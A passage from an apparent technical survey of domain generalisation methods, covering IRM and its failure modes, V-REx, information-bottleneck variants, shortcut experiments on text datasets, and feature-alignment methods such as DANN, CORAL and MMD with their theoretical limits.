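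When there is more than one invariant predictor, IRM still has to select one. In another constructed problem, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain and the other has a loss of $0.47+0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by domain. If $\theta$ is negative in every training domain, IRM selects the second predictor, which is worse wherever $\theta$ is positive.

### Networks that fit every training example

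Large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes IRMv1's penalty almost uninformative. For squared error, each example's contribution to the penalty's gradient term has a factor of $Y-\phi(X)$. If the network outputs the correct label for every training example, this factor is always zero, so the penalty is zero in every domain.

Classification works the same way. If a network gives an example the score $s$ and the label is $y=\pm1$, that example contributes

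$$\frac{-ys}{1+e^{ys}}$$

to the gradient. A correct score of 20 contributes about $-4\times10^{-8}$, and the penalty squares the average of these contributions.

A network that fits the training data almost perfectly has a penalty near zero, however it achieved the fit. Lopez-Paz proposes that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most training examples, then memorise the ones that contradict it. For example, a network could learn "green means cow" and memorise the few cows on beaches. Its training penalty would be as close to zero as that of a network that recognises cows by shape, but it would misclassify a new cow on a beach. The original constraint has the same problem on a finite sample, because no other classifier can improve on zero error.

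The penalty can therefore guide training only while the network still makes errors or has low confidence. This follows from the formula, but it is unclear how much of IRM's performance in large networks this limit explains.

### Penalising unequal risks

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which replaces the gradient penalty with the variance of the risks across training domains:

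$$\min_\phi\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}}R^e(\phi)+\gamma\,\operatorname{Var}_{e}\big(R^e(\phi)\big).$$

V-REx corrects the two-bit failure. The predictor that IRMv1 wrongly selects has risks of about 0.151 and 0.167 in the two training domains, and V-REx penalises this difference. When $\gamma$ is large, V-REx selects the stable predictor $0.8X_1$, which has a risk of 0.18 in both domains, the lowest of any symmetric predictor with equal training risks.

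However, V-REx assumes that the stable features predict equally well in every domain. The regression example from the previous section violates this assumption because the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The invariant predictor $\hat Y=X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal errors is $\hat Y=X_2$, with an error of 1 in both domains. With a large $\gamma$, V-REx relies entirely on $X_2$, an effect of $Y$ that IRM was designed to exclude.

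V-REx also doesn't solve the problem of having too few training domains. In the Gaussian example, the predictor that uses the sum of the spurious features has the same risk in both training domains, so the variance penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to this objective and several similar ones. V-REx doesn't help a network that fits all its training data either, because its risk is then close to zero in every training domain.

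### Keeping less information

Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, address spurious features that pass the constraint alongside the stable ones. Their method, IB-IRM, adds a cost for the information that the representation keeps. In penalty form,

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2\Big]+\gamma\,H(\phi(X)),$$

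where the entropy $H$ measures how much information the features carry. If the stable features already predict the label well, an extra spurious feature increases $H$ and hardly lowers the risk, so it is not worth keeping.

Li, Shen and colleagues explain the idea in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* with a classifier that may use only one feature. The invariance constraint excludes features whose link to the label varies between training domains, and minimising the risk then selects the stable feature from those that remain. This works only if the stable feature is the better predictor. In the Gaussian example, the sum of the spurious features is right 98% of the time and the stable feature 84%, so a one-feature limit would select the sum.

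The bottleneck is also meant to prevent a failure called geometric skew, which can occur even when the stable feature classifies every example correctly. Training tends to favour classifiers with small weights, and using a shortcut for most examples and the stable feature only for the exceptions can require smaller weights than using the stable feature for everything. The bottleneck penalises information, which discourages use of the shortcut as an extra feature.

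Li and colleagues tested these methods on a ten-digit version of Colored MNIST. In one training domain, each digit always appeared in its own colour. In the other, 90% of images had the matching colour and the rest had a random one. All test images had random colours. ERM scored 11.2% on the test domain, close to guessing, while IRM reached 58.0% and IB-IRM 71.8%. Adding only the bottleneck to ERM gave 58.5%, so on this dataset the bottleneck and the invariance penalty helped about equally and worked better together. Li and colleagues' own variant scored 74.2%, but its lead over IB-IRM was smaller than its reported spread of 4.8 points.

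### A text study with informative domains

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 under conditions that avoid most of these problems. The linear layer they trained on DistilBERT's 768 fixed features is too small to memorise the roughly 70,000 to 100,000 training texts in each dataset. They also made sure one known shortcut differed in strength between the two training domains.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. For each task they created a shortcut in three ways:

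- **Label-generated:** they inserted words that depended on the label, as described in the previous section.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted words. The words misrepresented that variable 1% of the time in one training domain, 10% in the other and always at test.
- **Selection bias:** they inserted nothing and chose which texts to include. For films, 70% of one training domain and 90% of the other consisted of long romances and short thrillers, while the test set had only short romances and long thrillers. They used star ratings in the same way for book reviews, and article length for news.

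The table shows IRMv1's accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the test with the reversed shortcut, and the second is for new data from the training domains.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | +55.5 / −5.6 | +38.1 / −4.1 | +58.1 / −2.2 |
| Confounding | +13.7 / −3.6 | +45.5 / −11.7 | +6.9 / −2.2 |
| Selection bias | +17.7 / −5.5 | +8.0 / −4.5 | +49.2 / −7.8 |

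IRMv1 scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher on all nine reversed tests, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower in distribution. The gains are somewhat overstated because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ using accuracy on reversed test data that a user would not have.

IRM's gains on confounding shortcuts are the least reliable. In the experiments used to choose $\lambda$, ERM beat IRMv1 on these shortcuts for every dataset, noise level and value of $\lambda$. On news without label noise, for example, ERM reached 87.5% and IRMv1 82.9% at $\lambda=100$. This conflicts with the main results and with the paper's statement that IRM consistently did best in the search.

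In the first of two further tests, IRMv1 often started to discard the shortcut even when its strength differed only slightly between the training domains, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

The other test varied label noise, which makes the text less informative relative to the shortcut. As noise increased, ERM's accuracy on the reversed tests fell steeply, while IRMv1's changed much less. In the search experiments with label-generated shortcuts on news, ERM's accuracy fell from 80.7% without noise to 30.9% with 25% noise, while IRMv1's at $\lambda=100$ rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. IRMv1 beat ERM on this dataset only when the labels were noisy enough to favour the shortcut.

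### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also used shortcuts already present in the data, such as the correlation between gender and profession in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, and selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and never in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels so that gender could compete with job vocabulary, which is a strong predictor of profession.

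Across ten pairs of professions, mean test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gains were larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is a more useful clue when the job descriptions resemble each other. Results varied widely between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, IRMv1 raised accuracy from ERM's 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. In a single run with six professions, ERM alone scored 70.6% on the reversed test, so relying on gender does little harm when the text makes the classes easy to separate.

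In the actor-name experiment from the previous section, where the shortcut carries some meaning, a strong penalty reduced the classifier's dependence on names but didn't eliminate it. At $\lambda=100$, accuracy with misleading names was 67.1%, compared with 57.4% for ERM. With matching names, it was 72.6%, compared with 87.0% for ERM. A misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, but it raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points, so the penalty had overcorrected for positive reviews.

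The best $\lambda$ also depended on how common the names were. With names in 25% of reviews, $\lambda=50$ gave slightly better overall accuracy than ERM (72.8% against 71.7%) and cut the average damage caused by a misleading name from 29.1 points to 11.5.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built domains in which its strength differed while the useful signal stayed the same, as IRM requires. Natural groupings may not meet either condition. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the domains were genres of text, and helped more when the researchers built domains that differed in a known bias.

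The design also keeps class frequencies constant, which matters when the label causes the text. Suppose a word appears in 20% of romance plots and 5% of thriller plots. If the genres are equally common, a plot containing the word has an 80% chance of being a romance. If only 20% of plots are romances, the chance is 50%. The word is just as common within each genre in both cases, but no single classifier is optimal for both, so IRM's constraint would rule out a useful feature.

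### Lopez-Paz's assessment

Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, said in his November 2026 essay that evidence that it outperforms ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons. One is that a class label provides only a few bits of information per example, which leaves many patterns consistent with the data. The other is that IRM's two-level optimisation problem is hard to solve.

In the Gaussian example, IRM picks the wrong predictor even with unlimited data and an exact solution, so difficult optimisation can't be the whole explanation. A lack of information explains this failure better, because nothing in the labels from two domains distinguishes the spurious sum from a stable feature. More informative labels might help, but so would a third domain.

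Lopez-Paz suggests looking for invariance in the answers of language models, which are long enough to show some of the reasoning behind them. A classifier's output of "waterbird" doesn't show whether it used the bird or the lake, but a written explanation might. His procedure asks a model to list perspectives that could change the answer to a question, answer from each one, and then identify what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives could be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer. An optional final step is to train the model on the common answer.

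He reports no experiments and acknowledges several weaknesses. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Too many perspectives could leave nothing meaningful in common. Perspectives generated by one model also share the errors of its training data, so detecting those errors would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

His book *The Invariance Principle* (2026) appears to be more optimistic about IRM itself. Penguin Random House describes the family of IRM algorithms as the principle's "practical incarnation", though this is promotional copy and gives no results. The essay considers the main argument against pursuing invariance at all, that a model with enough data would see every correlation in every domain and would not need an explicit principle. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new domains, so models will always face some data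 unlike their training data.

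## What do the other methods hold constant, and can the requirements conflict?

Domain generalisation is a problem, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is one principle for solving it. Papers differ on whether to classify IRM as a domain generalisation method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count it among the nine domain generalisation algorithms in the first release of DomainBed, their software for comparing such methods. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) lists it beside domain adaptation and transfer learning, as a related line of research. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the nine algorithms all assume some invariance but differ in which one.

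IRM holds the best classifier constant across environments, while the most similar methods hold the distribution of the features constant, either overall or within each class. On some data, these requirements conflict.

### Three conditions on the features

Write $Z=\phi(X)$ for the features and $E$ for the domain. The table gives each condition and its meaning for scans from several hospitals.

| Method | Condition | Meaning |
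|---|---|---|
| Alignment | $Z \perp E$ | The features don't reveal which hospital a scan came from. |
| Class-wise alignment | $Z \perp E \mid Y$ | Among patients with the same diagnosis, the features don't reveal the hospital. |
| IRM | $Y \perp E \mid Z$ | Among scans with the same features, each diagnosis is equally likely at every hospital. |

IRM's condition takes this form for an unrestricted classifier and is weaker for a linear one. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) calls the three conditions independence, separation and sufficiency. These names come from fairness research, where $E$ is a protected attribute instead of a domain.

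Features that take the same value for every input satisfy both alignment conditions on any dataset, so only the training error keeps these methods from discarding all information about the input. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that on PACS, moderate class-wise alignment improved accuracy on the unseen domain, most at a penalty weight of 0.01. Much stronger alignment made accuracy collapse because it removed information about the label as well as the domain.

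### What happens when class proportions differ

Alignment and IRM's condition can hold together only if every domain has the same class proportions. The proof takes two lines:

$$P(y\mid e)=\sum_z P(y\mid z,e)\,P(z\mid e)$$

$$\phantom{P(y\mid e)}=\sum_z P(y\mid z)\,P(z)=P(y).$$

The first line is true of any features. In the second line, IRM's condition removes $e$ from the first factor and alignment removes it from the second. If 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 70% at another, no features can satisfy both conditions, however much data there is. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) uses such differences in class proportions to derive a lower bound on the error of aligned features.

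Combining the two kinds of alignment is worse still. With two classes and a share $p_e$ of positives in domain $e$, class-wise alignment gives

$$P(z\mid e)=p_e\,P(z\mid Y=1)+(1-p_e)\,P(z\mid Y=0).$$

Overall alignment requires this to be the same at $p_e=0.3$ and $p_e=0.7$. That is possible only if $P(z\mid Y=1)=P(z\mid Y=0)$, which means the features carry no information about the diagnosis.

Class-wise alignment doesn't guarantee IRM's condition either. Suppose a binary feature matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at both hospitals, for sick and healthy patients alike. Class-wise alignment holds exactly. But among scans where the feature is 1, the probability of pneumonia is

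$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}\approx0.79$$

at the first hospital and about 0.95 at the second. As with the word that was more common in romance plots than in thrillers, no single classifier is optimal in both domains, so IRM would reject a useful feature. With two classes in different proportions, class-wise alignment and IRM's condition can hold together only if the features determine the label with certainty.

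Federici and colleagues relate all three conditions through mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable tells about another and is zero when they are independent:

$$I(E;Z\mid Y)+I(E;Y)=I(E;Y\mid Z)+I(E;Z).$$

The terms measure, from left to right, the violation of class-wise alignment, the difference in class proportions, the violation of IRM's condition and the violation of alignment. In the hospital example, with equal numbers of scans from each hospital, class-wise alignment holds and the class proportions contribute 0.119 bits. The right-hand side adds up to the same amount, with 0.044 bits from the violation of IRM's condition and 0.075 from the violation of alignment. A different representation could shift the violation from one of these two terms to the other but couldn't bring their sum below 0.119 bits. If the class proportions were the same across hospitals,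 class-wise alignment would imply both of the other conditions.

When features satisfy class-wise alignment, Federici and colleagues use Bayes' rule to correct the predictions. They multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of that class's frequency at test to its frequency in training, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this turns the first hospital's 0.79 into the second hospital's 0.95. The correction requires knowing how common the disease is at the new hospital, and domain generalisation provides no data from there.

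### Equal proportions are not enough for alignment

In Colored MNIST both classes are equally common in every domain, so the three conditions don't conflict. Alignment still fails to exclude colour, because colour alone gives no information about which training domain an image came from. Half of the images in each one are red.

Shape alone also passes, but a representation that keeps both colour and shape does not. The two agree in 65% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other, so their joint distribution differs between the domains. A method that must align its features exactly would therefore have to drop one of them. Colour is the better predictor in training, so minimising training error would favour keeping colour. The resulting model could do worse than one trained in the ordinary way, which makes some use of shape.

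Class-wise alignment rules out colour because 80% of images labelled 1 are red in one training domain and 90% in the other.

### Whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) connects the choice between overall and class-wise independence to the direction of causation. The theory concerns an attribute $W$, such as scanner type, that should not affect the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if changing $W$ in any case, with everything else about it fixed, would not change the output. Researchers can rarely observe the same case with a different $W$, but counterfactual invariance implies a pattern in ordinary data that they can check. The pattern depends on the causal direction.

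Suppose the label causes the input, as when a disease causes shadows on a scan. Suppose also that doctors use portable scanners mainly for very ill patients. A predictor that relies only on the shadows will give higher scores to portable scans, because more of those patients have the disease. Its scores are related to the scanner overall, but not among patients with the same diagnosis. Class-wise independence is therefore the correct requirement, and requiring overall independence would penalise the predictor for detecting the disease.

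The opposite holds when the input causes the label, as when the text of a review leads readers to vote it helpful. Let $W$ be the reviewer's tone. The product category influences both the tone and how freely readers vote. Clear writing earns votes and is unrelated to tone, so the scores of a predictor that uses only clarity are independent of tone.

Among the reviews that readers found helpful, however, clarity and tone are related. In categories where readers vote freely, even unclear reviews count as helpful, and those categories have their own typical tone. Class-wise independence would reject the correct predictor here. (This argument also assumes that nobody selected the reviews in a way that links tone to helpfulness.)

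A counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the relevant independence condition, but a predictor can satisfy the condition without being counterfactually invariant. Substituting the domain for $W$ is also risky, because the theory is about changing one attribute of a case, while a move to another hospital can change the scanner, the patients and the frequency of the disease at once.

### Three versions of Colored MNIST

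Federici and colleagues tested the conditions on Colored MNIST and two variants of it. In one variant, digit frequencies differ between domains, and the digit determines the label up to random noise. In the other, class frequencies differ between domains, and the label determines which digits appear. Because the only relevant content of an image is its colour and digit, they could optimise each condition directly, without the approximations that neural networks need. The table shows whether each condition lowered test error while keeping useful information about the image.

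| Dataset | Alignment | Class-wise alignment | IRM's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digit frequencies vary | No | No | Yes |
| Class frequencies vary | No | Yes | No |

When digit frequencies vary, class-wise alignment fails because digits 0 to 4 share a label, and an unusually large number of 3s among images with that label can still indicate the domain. When class frequencies vary, IRM's condition fails for the same reason as in the hospital example. No representation satisfies it in that dataset. Even constant features fail, because the class proportions still differ between domains.

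Inputs cause labels in both the review example and the variant with changing digit frequencies, but overall independence works only for the reviews. In the reviews, tone was unrelated to clarity, the useful part of the input, whereas in the digit variant the domain changes how often each digit appears. The right condition therefore depends on both the causal direction and whether the domain changes the useful features, the class proportions or only the irrelevant features.

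The trained networks did worse than you would expect from the table. IRM was far from the ideal result on both variants, including the one where its condition is correct. Federici and colleagues attribute this to the approximations in its training objective. Class-wise alignment did poorly on the variant that suits it because its training procedure was unstable. All this evidence comes from small artificial images, where the researchers knew exactly what changed.

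### From good features to matching statistics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* why matching statistics across domains should help. They treat an image as the product of core factors, such as an animal's shape, and non-core factors, such as its background. A predictor is optimal in a new domain if it ignores the non-core factors, has the lowest possible training loss, and is applied only to core factors that also occurred in training. The last condition limits what these methods can do, because learning to ignore backgrounds doesn't teach a model to recognise an animal that was absent from its training data.

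If a network's features depend only on the core factors, and those factors have the same distribution in every domain, the feature distributions match across domains. The losses also match, which is the property V-REx enforces. Alignment methods rely on the converse, that matching the distributions will produce features that ignore the background. Zhang and colleagues expect matching to encourage this but don't prove that it must, and colour in Colored MNIST is a counterexample for alignment.

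A more direct approach uses pairs of images with the same content but different backgrounds, and penalises the network for giving them different outputs. This constrains individual predictions instead of whole distributions, and it needs only one training domain, but such pairs are hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers cut out the object with a segmentation tool and pasted it onto another image's background. A few hundred of these pairs, or even fewer, improved results significantly, while pairs made by cropping, scaling or flipping an image did not. The improvement therefore depended on changing the factor that varied between domains, which the researchers had to identify first.

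### The main families of methods

The table compares these conditions with the other common approaches. The column on shifts lists what each method's assumptions suggest, and experiments may not confirm it.

| Family | What it constrains | Needs domain labels? | Shift it suits in principle | Explicit invariance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | One classifier is optimal in every domain | Yes | A spurious feature whose link to the label varies across training domains | Yes |
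| Alignment | Features have the same distribution in every domain | Yes | A change of style, with the same classes and content in the same proportions | Yes |
| Class-wise alignment | Features have the same distribution within each class | Yes | A change of style where labels cause inputs | Yes |
| V-REx | The average loss is the same in every domain | Yes | A varying spurious feature, where all domains are equally hard | Yes |
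| Meta-learning | A training step that helps some domains should help others | Usually | New domains that differ in the same ways as the training domains | No |
| Self-supervision | Features must also solve a task that needs no human labels | Usually not | A change of style that leaves the structure of objects intact | Only in versions that match two views of an input |
| Adversarial inputs | Predictions should withstand small, deliberately harmful changes | Usually not | Changes similar to the ones used in training | Yes, to those changes, but not to the domain |
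| Weight averaging | The final parameters are an average over several models or training steps | No | No particular kind | No |
| Pre-training | Training starts from features learned on a large, varied dataset | No | Changes that the pre-training data already cover | No |

Two of the boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. Meta-learning has no explicit invariance condition, but Zhang and colleagues note that a well-known version, MLDG, in effect rewards agreement between the loss gradients of different domains. That makes it similar to methods that match gradients explicitly. Some alignment methods are also called "adversarial" because they train the features to increase the error of a second network, which is trained to predict the domain. They don't alter the inputs, so they belong with alignment.

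Weight averaging and pre-training don't explicitly require anything to stay constant across domains, but they still depend on something carrying over to the new domain. A pre-trained model can recognise a cow on a beach if its features already separate cows from scenery, but nothing in the later training objective ensures that they do. These methods avoid the conflicts described above because the user doesn't have to choose which distribution should stay constant. However, their failures are harder to predict because the user has no stated condition to check against the new domain.

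## Does making domains look alike in feature space help?

The usual argument for aligning features across domains relies on the bound on test-domain error from the first section. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved this bound for two-class domain adaptation in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009).

### The bound and its third term

Every classifier $f$ in a family $\mathcal H$ satisfies $R^t(f)\le R^s(f)+D(s,t)+\lambda$ for a training domain $s$ and a test domain $t$. If risk means the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, the last two terms are

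$$D(s,t)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|P_s(h\ne h')-P_t(h\ne h')\big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R^s(h)+R^t(h)\big].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. On the test domain, $f$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on the test domain than on the training domain $s$. On $s$, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The test error of $f$ is therefore at most its error on $s$, plus $D$, plus the errors of $h^*$ on both domains, which sum to $\lambda$.

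Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a divergence closely related to $D$ from unlabelled inputs, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If that classifier does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero. This suggests learning features from which no classifier can recognise the domain.

But $\lambda$ also depends on the features. Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on cases where it is small, since otherwise no classifier in the family does well on both domains. When a network learns its own representation $\phi$, however, the classifiers can use only $\phi$'s output, so changing $\phi$ can make even the best of them perform badly.

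*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which alignment raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, its worst possible value. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is always right.

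Now let $\phi$ add 1 to the training inputs and subtract 1 from the test inputs. Both domains' features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But the positives lie above 0.5 in the training domain and below 0.5 in the test domain. Any prediction a classifier makes at a given feature value is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so its error rates in the two domains always sum to 1.

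If $\phi$ instead replaced each test input $x$ with $2-x$, the features would still match, and the alignment would do no harm because the positives would lie above 0.5 in both domains. A learner needs labels from both domains to tell the good alignment from the bad one. In domain generalisation it has labels for all the training domains, so a bad alignment among them would show up as training error, but it has no such check for the unseen domain.

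### Training against a domain classifier

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns features that a domain classifier can't use to tell domains apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, designed it for domain adaptation, where it aligns the training data with unlabelled test inputs. In domain generalisation it can only align the training domains with one another.

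The network has the usual classifier $w$, which predicts the label, and a second classifier $c$, which estimates from the features how likely each domain is. The domain classifier's loss is

$$L_{dom}(\phi,c)=-\mathbb E\big[\log c_E(\phi(X))\big],$$

where $c_E$ is the probability it gives to the correct domain. With a weight $\alpha$ on this loss, DANN solves

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_c\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)-\alpha\,L_{dom}(\phi,c).$$

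Each training step goes as follows.

1. The network computes features for a batch of images, then the label loss and the domain loss.
2. The optimiser changes $w$ to lower the label loss and $c$ to lower the domain loss.
3. It changes $\phi$ to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.

The third step adds a gradient reversal layer between $\phi$ and $c$. As defined in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. Ordinary gradient descent then trains $\phi$ and $c$ at the same time.

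If $c$ is flexible enough and fully trained, its loss equals $H(E)-I(E;Z)$, the uncertainty about the domain minus what the features reveal about it. Raising that loss therefore lowers $I(E;Z)$, the measure of misalignment from the previous section. A weak domain classifier misses much of the misalignment. If $c$ is linear, for example, it can do no better than guess once the average features agree across domains, so DANN would enforce only equal averages. Even a perfect domain classifier doesn't constrain where each class lies in feature space. Only the label loss does that, and only in the training domains.

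Class-conditional DANN, or CDANN, also gives the label to the domain classifier:

$$L_{dom}(\phi,c)=-\mathbb E\big[\log c_E(\phi(X),Y)\big].$$

*DART* (2018), an adaptation method, does this by multiplying the features by a vector that is 1 for the image's class and 0 for every other. Each class then fills its own block of the domain classifier's input, so the classifier can compare dogs with dogs. DART has to use predicted labels in the test domain, whereas a domain generalisation method has true labels for every domain it aligns.

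What the domain classifier can learn from features and label together is

$$I(E;Z,Y)=I(E;Y)+I(E;Z\mid Y).$$

The first term comes from the class proportions, so no choice of $\phi$ can change it. The reversed gradient can therefore reduce only the second term, the difference between domains within each class. CDANN does not match class proportions, which helps when they differ between domains. But it compares domains within each class, so each comparison uses fewer examples. DomainNet, a large image benchmark, has 345 classes, so a batch of 32 images from one domain is missing at least 313 of them.

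### Matching means, covariances and kernel distances

Two other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula for the distance between two sets of features, which avoids training two networks against each other. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) group them with DANN and CDANN and see the penalty as the key difference.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares simple statistics. In the version that Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), the penalty covers both means and covariances. One way to write it for a pair of training domains is

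$$\|m_e-m_{e'}\|^2+\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2,$$

where $m_e$ is the mean feature vector in domain $e$, $C_e$ is the covariance matrix, and the second term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The training objective is the label loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

CORAL matches only means and covariances across domains. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one domain and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. It has mean 0 and variance 1 in both, so the penalty is zero, even though a domain classifier could tell the two domains apart almost perfectly by checking for values of exactly ±1.

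The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a kernel $k$, which scores how similar two feature vectors are. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be independent draws from one domain's features, and $U$ and $U'$ from the other's. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(Z,Z')]+\mathbb E[k(U,U')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(Z,U)].$$

This compares similarity within each domain to similarity between them. With the Gaussian kernel $k(z,u)=\exp(-\|z-u\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With the dot product $k(z,u)=z\cdot u$, it reduces to the squared distance between the means. With $(1+z\cdot u)^2$, it compares means and second moments, much as CORAL does.

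In practice, the kernel's width $\sigma$ determines which differences affect training. For the ±1 feature and the normal one, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 0.044 at $\sigma=1$ but below $10^{-8}$ at $\sigma=10$. Both kernels can detect the difference in theory, but the second value would have little effect on training, and noise from small batches would be much larger. Like DANN, MMD does not use the labels unless the user computes it separately for each class.

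Work on second-order statistics continues with *CPCANet*, in which Chen and Seghouane build on common principal component analysis. This analysis assumes that the domains share the same principal directions but lets the variance along each direction differ. CORAL also requires equal variances, so its constraint is stricter.

### What alignment costs when class proportions differ

DANN, CORAL and MMD compare the features of whole domains, so they treat a difference in class proportions as a mismatch to remove. If the feature distributions match exactly, a classifier that uses those features predicts each class at the same rate in every domain. When the true class proportions differ, it must therefore make errors in at least one domain.

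Take the two hospitals where 30% and 70% of patients have pneumonia, and suppose that the features have exactly the same distribution at both. Any classifier of those features then predicts pneumonia for the same share $q$ of patients at each hospital. At the first hospital, $q$ can differ from 0.3 only because of errors, so the error rate is at least $|q-0.3|$. At the second it is at least $|0.7-q|$. Together,

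$$R^1+R^2\;\ge\;|q-0.3|+|0.7-q|\;\ge\;0.4.$$

The average error is therefore at least 20%, even if the original scans show the disease clearly enough for a perfect diagnosis. A low error at one hospital also doesn't mean the classifier will do well at the other. If it is perfect at the first, then $q=0.3$, and it misdiagnoses at least 40% of patients at the second.

If alignment is only partial, so that the classifier's share of positive predictions can differ by $\delta$ between the hospitals, the minimum falls to $0.4-\delta$. With more than two classes, half the sum of the absolute differences in class frequencies replaces 0.4.

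*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* reaches the same conclusion with a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$. Whenever the labels differ between domains by at least as much as the features do,

$$R^1+R^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y^1,Y^2)-d_{JS}(Z^1,Z^2)\big)^2.$$

When features are perfectly aligned, the second distance is zero. In the hospital example, the square of the first distance is 0.119, which is the difference in class proportions, in bits, from the previous section. This makes the bound about 6 percentage points, whereas counting predictions gave 40. The paper acknowledges that its bound is not always the tightest. In the example with reversed labels, the bound is zero, although the true combined error is 1.

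*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from this result that methods that align features and minimise training-domain error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. This criticism is fair for exact alignment. But the theorem only gives a minimum error, and a network whose error is well above that minimum could still improve as its features become more alike.

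The 2019 paper also trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets, chosen from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. Accuracy on the test dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that differences in class frequency caused the decline, because matching the wrong classes during alignment could produce the same curve.

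CORAL can avoid this problem because it matches so few properties of the feature distributions. Suppose a feature takes the value 1.53 for sick patients and −0.65 for healthy ones at the first hospital, and 0.65 and −1.53 at the second. Its mean is 0 and its variance 1 at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero up to rounding, yet the rule "pneumonia if the feature is positive" is always right. DANN with a flexible domain classifier would penalise this feature, as would MMD with a suitable kernel.

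In domain generalisation, unlike in unsupervised adaptation, every training example has a label. The learner can therefore resample the data until each class makes up the same share of every training domain, or align features within each class, as CDANN does. Either method removes the conflict during training, but a new hospital can still have different class proportions.

### Where an unseen domain's features fall

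An alignment penalty lowers $D$ between pairs of training domains, but the test error depends on $D$ between a training domain and the unseen one. For example, a network could learn to cancel the tints of the three training scanners but leave a fourth scanner's tint in the features.

Galstyan and colleagues looked for this gap directly. They used labelled data from unseen domains, for analysis only, and split the error there into four parts:

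- the error on the training domains;
- the extra error that remains even for a linear classifier fitted to the unseen domains' own features;
- the extra error from requiring one linear classifier to serve training and unseen domains alike;
- the extra error because training did not find that shared classifier.

They also measured how well a linear classifier could use the features to tell the domains apart. One of their datasets was a variant of Colored MNIST in which every domain assigns each digit its own random colour. All the algorithms, including ERM, produced features that looked alike across the training domains, but the unseen domain remained easy to recognise and the error there was usually above 80%. Even ERM's features matched across the training domains, at least by this linear test, so a penalty on overall mismatch probably had little to correct.

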